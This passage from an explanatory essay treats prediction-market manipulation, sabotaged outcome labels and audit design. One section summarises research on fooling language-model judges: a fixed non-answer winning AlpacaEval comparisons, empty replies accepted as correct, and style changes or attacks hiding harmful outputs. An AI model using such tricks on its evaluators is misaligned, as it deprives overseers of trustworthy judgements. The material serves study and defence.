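In August 2026, after press reports of the study, Polymarket began to settle on an average price. From 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push confined to the final ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. As the table shows, such pushes stopped helping underdogs. The late surge in close contests was 3.3 times as large as in other contracts in the 79 days before the change, but there was no detectable difference in the 79 days from 14 August. Dai and colleagues found little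 sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute instead.

They also followed 921 wallets that had met their test for manipulators before the change. The wallets' profits on manipulated contracts then fell from $7.4 million to $8,000. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since the researchers had again selected the wallets for their past profits. Publicity may also have deterred some traders. But the disappearance of the surge in close contests doesn't depend on which wallets they selected, so it is good evidence that averaging worked.

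### Prices that look wrong without an attack

Prediction-market prices can also look miscalibrated when nobody is manipulating them. A winning contract pays nothing until the market formally settles, and until then the buyer can't use the money elsewhere. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, express this as

price = probability × D,

where D is the present value of a dollar that arrives at settlement. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "no" cost about 96 cents. Buyers may have been almost certain of winning and still wanted a 4% return for locking up their money for most of a year. A calibration check that read the price as a probability would record an error of about four percentage points.

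The gap usually shrinks as settlement approaches, but it can remain even after everyone knows the result, because formal settlement takes time and prices move in fixed steps. Gebele and Matthes studied near-certain contracts in markets that lasted at least two weeks and found that adjusting for the delay removed 48% to 88% of the link between time to settlement and apparent miscalibration. The true share may be lower, because some of what they attribute to locked-up money could reflect remaining doubt about the result.

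The cost of locking up money cannot explain the mispricing of the five-minute contracts. At 4% a year, waiting five minutes for a dollar costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. That cost would also lower favourites' prices below their true chance of winning, whereas late pushes made favourites lose more often than their prices implied.

### The cost of a slower response

A longer recalibration window makes an attack just before an update less effective. With a four-week window, the week with 100 forgeries would lower A's rate only to 44%, so the team would keep acting on A's reports and avoid losing 50 hours. But if A's accuracy suddenly fell to 20%, the four-week rate would be 42.5% after one week and 35% after two. The team would act on bad reports for a week longer than with a one-week window, losing 100 hours in that extra week. The longer window is therefore worth using only if these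 attacks are more than twice as common as real collapses in accuracy. It does not protect against forgeries that arrive after the update.

Random closing times make a brief push less likely to affect the settlement price, whereas averaging reduces the size of its effect. If the market could close at any moment in a given minute, a ten-second push would have a one-in-six chance of having its full effect. With a 60-second average, the push always has a sixth of its effect. Averaging is safer unless the price is so close to the line that a sixth of the push could carry it across, in which case random timing is safer. Dai and colleagues mention random closing times as a possible remedy, but Polymarket's change tested only averaging.

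Delaying new data does little harm when nobody needs it at once. Developers can wait a day for a Wikipedia snapshot, but a bank needs fraud alerts immediately. A triage system can partly avoid this conflict by acting on reports as soon as they arrive but leaving them out of the observed rate until someone has reviewed them. This keeps unreviewed forgeries from distorting the next update, although they can still mislead the team in the meantime.

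High-stakes decisions may need a separate check, because a good record on small decisions is weak evidence about large ones. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) describes sellers who are honest in small transactions and cheat in large ones. If a seller completes 99 honest sales of $10 and then cheats on one of $1,000, 99% of the sales were honest, but they account for only about half of the money.

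Before acting on A's reports, the triage team could investigate 60 of them at random and go ahead only if at least 25 are true. This would miss about 9% of attacks like the one above and wrongly stop the team in about 5% of normal weeks. It would take 60 hours, more than the 50 hours the team loses to the attack. If the hours spent and saved by acting were 20 times as large, the team would lose 1,000 hours to the attack, and the check would be worthwhile if the chance of an attack on that decision were above about 11%.

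The team could reduce the burden of checking by doing it only when something looks unusual. Labels arrive too late to help, but the jump from 200 reports to 300 is visible at once. A patient attacker could avoid this trigger by sending fewer forgeries. The trigger would also go off during real emergencies, when honest sources send more reports and a delay does the most harm.

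## False labels: what calibration means when outcomes are misrecorded

Even a careful check before a large decision relies on an accurate record of how earlier cases turned out. Label sabotage corrupts that record. An attacker who can access the triage team's case log, or influence someone who writes in it, can do this without sending any reports.

### Thirty wrong entries

Source A sends 200 reports a week, of which 100 are true. Suppose the attacker records 30 of the true ones as false. The log then has 70 reports marked true, or 35%, while the system's predicted rate is 50%. The team mistakes this for ordinary overconfidence and recalibrates the system.

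| | Stated probability | Recorded rate | True rate | Gap on the records | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 50% | 35% | 50% | +15 points | 0 |
| After recalibration | 35% | 35% | 50% | 0 | −15 points |

The team's correction replaced an accurate probability with a wrong one. ECE for the whole stream is now zero when measured against the records but 3 percentage points when measured against the actual outcomes, because a fifth of all reports come from A and their probability is 15 points away from the true rate.

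The team still investigates A's reports, because their recorded rate remains above the 20% threshold. But if the team has been acting on them without investigating, which is worthwhile only when more than 40% are true, it now stops and loses the 50 hours a week it used to gain. An attacker could instead record 30 of A's false reports as true, which would raise the rate to 65% and make A look more reliable than it is.

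Correct labels eventually exposed the forgeries in the mimicry example, but here new labels keep confirming the wrong rate as long as the attacker falsifies the same share of them.

### Two flip rates

Let r be the true rate, a the share of true reports that the log lists as false, and b the share of false reports that it lists as true. Then

recorded rate = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b.

For A, this is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Solving for r gives

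r = (recorded rate − b)/(1 − a − b),

provided that a + b is less than 1. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It has the same form as the earlier estimate of a flood's base rate from a classifier's known error rates.

If the errors don't depend on the case, the formula also applies to individual probabilities. A system calibrated to the records will replace a correct probability p with b + (1 − a − b)p. With a and b both at 10%, it will give 82% to a report that has a 90% chance of being true, and 18% to one that has a 10% chance. The reports stay in the same order, so a monitor that checks only their ranking will miss the problem.

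The correction requires a and b, which can't be determined from the recorded labels alone because the labels give only one number, the recorded rate, and there are three unknowns. Each row below produces a recorded rate of exactly 35%.

| What happened | True rate | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Some true reports recorded as false | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Half of the true reports recorded as false | 70% | 50% | 0% |
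| Some false reports recorded as true | 20% | 0% | 18.75% |

With a million more records, the team could measure the 35% more precisely but still couldn't rule out any of the four. It needs some cases whose true outcome it knows from a source other than the log. It could plant 50 reports that it knows to be true, and if the log later lists 15 of them as false, a is about 30%. But an insider who recognises the planted reports will record them correctly. The team can avoid this by independently checking a random selection of real cases instead.

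### How large an audit has to be

In an audit, someone goes back to the evidence for a random sample of cases and establishes what really happened, without relying on the log. Let d be the share of audited cases that were true but recorded as false, minus the share that were false but recorded as true. Then

estimated true rate = recorded rate + d.

For a 95% chance of landing within a margin E, the sample needs about

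m = 1.96² × v/E²

cases, where v is the variance of the correction from one case to the next. In the example, 15% of entries need a correction of +1 and the rest need none, so v = 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. A margin of 5 percentage points therefore takes 196 cases. If the team threw away the log and estimated the rate from the audit alone, v would be 0.25 and it would need 385. Even a sabotaged log thus saves about half the work.

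A sends 10,400 reports a year, so 196 is under 2% of them. At an hour each, the audit would take 196 hours. If the wrong rate wastes 50 hours of the team's time a week, correcting it would make up for the audit in four weeks. The audit also gives a rough estimate of a. About 98 of the audited reports will be true, and the log will list about 29 of these as false, which puts a at 30%, give or take nine percentage points.

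Detecting false entries takes much less work than measuring how common they are. If 15% of entries are false, a random sample of 19 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are false, the same chance requires a sample of 299. One false entry doesn't prove sabotage, because clerks make mistakes too.

Auditing only the reports recorded as false would reduce the sample from 196 to 116 and save the team more time, but the team would miss every false report recorded as true.

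### Flips aimed at one subject

Both the formula and the overall correction assume that errors are spread evenly, but an attacker usually cares about particular cases. Suppose that 60 of A's 200 weekly reports concern one company and that half of those 60 are true. The attacker, a company insider, records all 30 true reports as false. The team audits A as a whole, correctly finds that a is 30%, and divides each subject's recorded rate by 0.7.

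| A's reports | Number | True rate | Recorded rate | After the average correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the company | 60 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| About everything else | 140 | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| Together | 200 | 50% | 35% | 50% |

The overall rate is now exactly right, but the correction has not improved calibration for the reports about the company and has worsened it for the others. If the system rates the two subjects separately, ECE for A's reports was 15 points before the correction and 30 after.

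The audit still contains evidence of this. Of 196 audited reports, about 59 will concern the company, and all of the roughly 29 false entries will be among them. An analyst who checks where the errors fall, and not just how many there are, will probably notice. The audit is unlikely to catch a single important false entry, though, because a sample of 196 from 10,400 reports has only about a 2% chance of including it.

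### Experiments with malicious labellers

Each false label among n cases moves the observed rate by 1/n, whichever case the attacker picks. A trained classifier is more fragile because some training cases affect it more than others. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed this in 2011 with support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes and depend mostly on the training cases near it. Labels flipped to do as much harm as possible reduced accuracy more than the same number flipped at random. Their defence assumed that any label might be wrong, which made the boundary depend on more of the training cases and less on each one. They measured classification errors rather than calibration, and a support vector machine's raw score must be calibrated before it can be used as a probability.

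Organisations often guard against bad labels by having several people label each case. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed the standard way of combining these labels. Their method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each person's error rates against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the people who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

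The method can learn a and b from recorded labels because each case has several labels and because it assumes that, given the true answer, people make their mistakes independently, which is not true of colluders.

Suppose five honest annotators are each right 80% of the time. Two colluders label 98% of cases correctly and give the same false answer on the remaining 2%. The method weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the person is right, so an honest vote counts for

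ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

and a colluder's for

ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89.

Even if all five honest annotators agree on one of the targeted cases, their total is 6.9 against the colluders' 7.8. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the method then gives the false answer a probability of 70%. A simple majority vote would have chosen the correct answer by five to two. Accepting the false answer also raises the colluders' estimated accuracy for the next round.

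Chenglin Miao and colleagues designed an attack of this kind in 2018 and tested it on real crowdsourcing data. Their malicious workers agree with the honest ones on cases they are unlikely to change, which gives their labels more weight on the cases they can change. The researchers measured success by how many final labels changed, so the effect on calibration has to be inferred. In the example, that effect is severe on the targeted 2% of cases and close to zero on the rest.

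### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to decide whether an answer is correct, safe or better than another. The person or program being judged writes the text that the model reads, and so can influence the label.

In an extreme case, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2025) submitted the same reply to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots. The reply answered none of the questions, but it won 86.5% of the comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for length. Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. Several accepted replies that contained no answer, in some cases just a punctuation mark. Accepting such replies raises b in the formula. Training a judge on such replies largely removed the weakness, at least for the kinds of reply they tried.

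Francisco Eiras and colleagues (2025) found errors in the other direction in judges that look for harmful output. When only the style of the text changed, the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some judges miss every harmful output.

These three papers report win rates and error rates, not ECE, but the formula shows roughly how the errors would affect a calibrated system. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful, and the judge normally misses 10% of those and raises no false alarms. The recorded rate is 9%. If a change of style raises the miss rate to 34%, the recorded rate falls to 6.6%. If an attack hides every harmful output, the recorded rate falls to zero, and a system recalibrated to those labels would state a risk of zero when the true rate was still 10%.

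Chungpa Lee and colleagues (2025) apply the flip-rate correction to such judges, using human-labelled cases, and widen the margin of error to account for uncertainty about a and b. This is sound when the judge's error rates stay constant. It fails if the judge is given manipulated text that the labelled sample didn't contain, for the same reason that the average correction failed for A.

The nearest thing to a direct measurement of calibration comes from the conformal experiments described earlier, in which a single malicious label lowered coverage.

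### Records that settle bets

People have a direct reason to tamper with a prediction market's record of an outcome, because it determines who gets paid. Researchers also use these records to score forecasters. ForecastBench, a test of language models that Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes some of its questions from Polymarket and similar sites. A false resolution can therefore make a good forecaster, human or AI, look worse than a bad one. Four cases since 2025 show different ways someone might tamper with the record.

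#### A vote on a minerals deal

Polymarket relies on a system called UMA to settle disputed bets. UMA accepts a proposed outcome unless someone puts up a bond to challenge it. After a challenge, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and the result decides the payout.

In March 2025, a $7 million Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal resolved to "yes", although there was no agreement. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large token holder cast enough "yes" votes to keep the outcome in place after a challenge. Polymarket conceded that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question, but it refused refunds and denied that the market had failed.

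*Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* puts that holder's share at roughly 25% of the voting power. Since that isn't a majority, other voters must have voted the same way. Neither article shows that the holder had bet on the market, and the evidence that the outcome was wrong is much stronger than the evidence of a motive. There is firmer evidence of a wider conflict of interest. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, which the second article summarises, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over a year, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets held over half of the votes in most disputes.

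A Polymarket spokeswoman replied that only 0.2% of contracts ever go to a vote. If that is right, wrong votes could change the observed rate over all contracts by at most 0.2 percentage points. The error would barely show in a site-wide calibration check, but a person who bet on one of those contracts could lose their whole stake.

#### An edited map of the front

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine that Polymarket has used to settle bets. In November 2025, the map showed a Russian advance at Myrnohrad that hadn't happened. A bet on the town's capture paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

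ISW acknowledged an unauthorised edit. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and that an unnamed source said he had been fired. ISW didn't confirm a dismissal or an internal investigation, and its statement on the edit didn't mention betting. The article offers no proof that the researcher had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had.

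The timing is also slightly unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places the change shortly before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while ISW dated it to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. The accounts would agree if 404 Media's time were for 16 November.

Bettors had put $1.3 million into the market, and Responsible Statecraft reports profits of up to 33,000%. A profit of that size implies a price of about 0.3 cents, or a stated probability of 0.3%. We can use that probability to calculate how a false record changes a forecaster's score.

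| Stated probability of capture | Brier score if recorded correctly | Brier score with the false record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.00001 | 0.994 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.810 |

The first forecaster was closer to the truth but gets the worse score. Over 100 questions, this one entry would add about 0.01 to the average, while the two leading models in the ConfidenceBench comparison were separated by less than 0.001.

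#### Threats to a reporter

On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported it. A Polymarket bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day did not count intercepted missiles. Bettors who would lose if the missile had not been intercepted began asking him to write that only interceptor fragments had fallen.

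Fabian (2026) reports in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that someone then circulated a forged email in which he appeared to promise a correction. An acquaintance offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. A man calling himself Haim then sent death threats with deadlines, mentioned Fabian's family and neighbourhood, and claimed that the report would cost his side $900,000. Fabian went to the police and left the report unchanged.

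The attempt to change the record failed in this case. The bettors' claim that the missile had been intercepted conflicted with what Fabian knew from the military and with footage of a large explosion. The $900,000 figure comes only from the sender of the threats. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. Fabian puts the total wagered at more than $14 million, and Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* puts it at over $15 million, probably because betting continued. When Protos published its article, the market had twice resolved to "yes" and was waiting for a final decision from UMA.

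#### A thermometer at Paris airport

Polymarket's bets on the daily high in Paris depended on one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Its readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The second jump, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C, took 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps that found no such spike at any other station in the area.

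Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint for tampering, based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", as quoted by DL News. The popular story that someone used a hairdryer comes from online speculation, and Euronews (2026) calls it unverified. The exact cause was still unconfirmed when Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim covered the case for CNN in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

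Reports also differ on how much was bet and won. Insurance Journal, citing Polymarket's data, gives about $1.4 million in bets for the two days together. Down (2026) gives up to €430,000 on some days, and dev.ua's *Criminals likely made tens of thousands of dollars at Polymarket* gives more than $500,000, which may be the same estimate in another currency. Kennedy and colleagues report winnings of $14,000 on 6 April and $20,000 on 15 April. For 15 April, NPR describes one trader who staked $119 and made $21,398, while dev.ua reports that three wallets earned over $280,000. Euronews puts one user's profit on 6 April at almost €30,000 and dates the second spike to 19 April, the day Polymarket switched to another station. Some of these profit figures could be correct at the same time, since several people can win the same bet, but none should be taken as the total.

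According to CommentCaMarche's *C'est terminé pour Polymarket* (2026), the French authorities opened an inquiry on 4 May and gave it to the national anti-cybercrime office, which also noted that Polymarket didn't verify its users' identities. The article describes suspected manipulation but mentions no charges. On 16 July, the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site (ANJ, *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) lists possible manipulation of bets among the regulator's concerns. Polymarket (2026) disagreed with the decision and said it would challenge it in France. The block rests on gambling law and doesn't establish that anyone heated the thermometer.

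If someone did heat the thermometer, whether the label was false depends on what the forecast was meant to predict. The reading of 22°C was correct for the contract, which paid according to the station's reading, but wrong for anyone forecasting the weather in Paris. Unlike the late purchases of Bitcoin, a heat source beside a thermometer changes only the reading.

### Several records and a delay

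Polymarket responded to the Paris case by using a station at Le Bourget airport to settle the bets. Critics quoted in Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) objected that the bets still depended on a single source of data. The median reading from several stations would be harder to falsify. If three stations read 18°C, 18.5°C and a false 22°C, the median is 18.5°C, and an attacker would have to tamper with a second station to move it much. The false reading has more effect on the average, which is 19.5°C.

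Additional records, like corroborating reports, help only if they are independent. If three records are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, a majority of them is wrong 0.7% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. One person who wrote to Fabian complained that an Indian news site was already quoting Fabian's account. Had Fabian given in, a market that counted news reports might have counted the changed sentence several times. Rival maps of Ukraine are a better check on ISW's. Bettors who suspected an earlier ISW entry, about a railway in Kupiansk, pointed out that two competing maps didn't show the same advance. That disagreement would have been a good reason to wait, though it didn't prove the entry false, since the front was hard to locate.

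Waiting would have been enough at Myrnohrad, where the false advance was gone by the next morning. Buyers of near-certain contracts seemed to want 4% a year for locking up their money, so a day's delay costs about 0.01 cents per dollar and two weeks' delay about 0.15 cents. In Paris, a day would have left time for a warning, because members of the weather association Infoclimat flagged the first spike that same evening. An official complaint took much longer, and Polymarket didn't reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea. A delay helps only if someone has the power to change the result before it becomes final.

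The threats to Fabian are an argument against relying on delay alone. They grew worse over several days while the bet was unsettled, and each new round of dispute gave the bettors another reason to press him. A market can reduce this pressure by fixing in advance which evidence counts and by not letting the outcome depend on one named person.

A triage team that already excludes unreviewed reports from the observed rate could exclude new labels until the objection period ends. Keeping every earlier version of an entry would also help, so later readers could see who changed it and when.

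### Appeals and conflicts of interest

Source A knows which of its own reports were true, so it could probably spot the 30 wrong entries if it could see its record. If it won appeals on only half of them, its recorded rate would rise from 35% to 42.5%, and the team would start acting on its reports again.

Appeals reduce a but do little about b, because a sender whose false report is recorded as true has no reason to complain. A team that allows appeals should therefore spend more of its audit time on undisputed entries, particularly those recorded as true.

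The people who decide an appeal also need to have no stake in it. UMA's vote is formally an appeal, but its voters can hold bets on the outcome. In August 2025, UMA limited who may propose an outcome to 37 approved addresses. This should prevent some bad proposals, but it doesn't restrict who votes in a dispute. Banning anyone with a stake from voting would address the problem more directly. The *Wall Street Journal* linked most active voters to betting accounts, which suggests that such a ban would catch careless offenders. Others could vote from one wallet and bet from another, which is the Sybil problem again, so the ban would also need identity checks.

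An organisation can enforce a conflict-of-interest rule more easily because it knows who its staff are. It could forbid them to bet on anything their work helps to settle, and require a second person to approve each change to the record. If ISW's map had required a second approval that night, no one could have made the edit alone.

### When the auditors are corrupt

One objection is that someone who can bribe or threaten the person who writes the record can do the same to the person who checks it. If A's auditors confirm the log, the audit returns 35% with a margin of error, and the team becomes more confident in a false rate.

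Auditors don't all have to be honest if the attacker can't choose which of them handles a case. Suppose three auditors, drawn at random from a pool of 30 for each case, check A's report and decide by majority vote. Suppose also that corrupt auditors always confirm a false entry and honest ones always correct it.

| Corrupt auditors out of 30 | One random auditor confirms a false entry | A random panel of three confirms it | A's rate as estimated with panels |
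|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2% | 49.7% |
| 12 | 40% | 35% | 44.8% |
| 18 | 60% | 65% | 40.2% |

With three corrupt auditors, the estimate is almost exactly the true 50%. With 12, it is five points too low, which is still far better than the log's 35%. Panels make the estimate worse once more than half of the pool is corrupt, and they triple the auditing time from 196 hours to 588. A permanent panel of three would be much weaker, because the attacker would know which two people to bribe. UMA's voting is also weaker, because the voters aren't drawn at random and a rich attacker can buy more votes.

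The reply is also less convincing for a single case when a lot of money depends on it. Corrupting 18 people to shift A's rate by ten points is unlikely to be worth the trouble, but a bettor facing a loss of $900,000 could afford to approach all of them. In such a case, evidence that outsiders can check is worth more than a larger panel. In Paris, amateur weather watchers, traders and an insurance specialist noticed the false readings by comparing the station with its neighbours and the temperature with the humidity. No attacker could have known in advance whom to bribe. The triage team can't rely on outsiders in this way, because most of its reports concern matters that only the sender and the staff can see.
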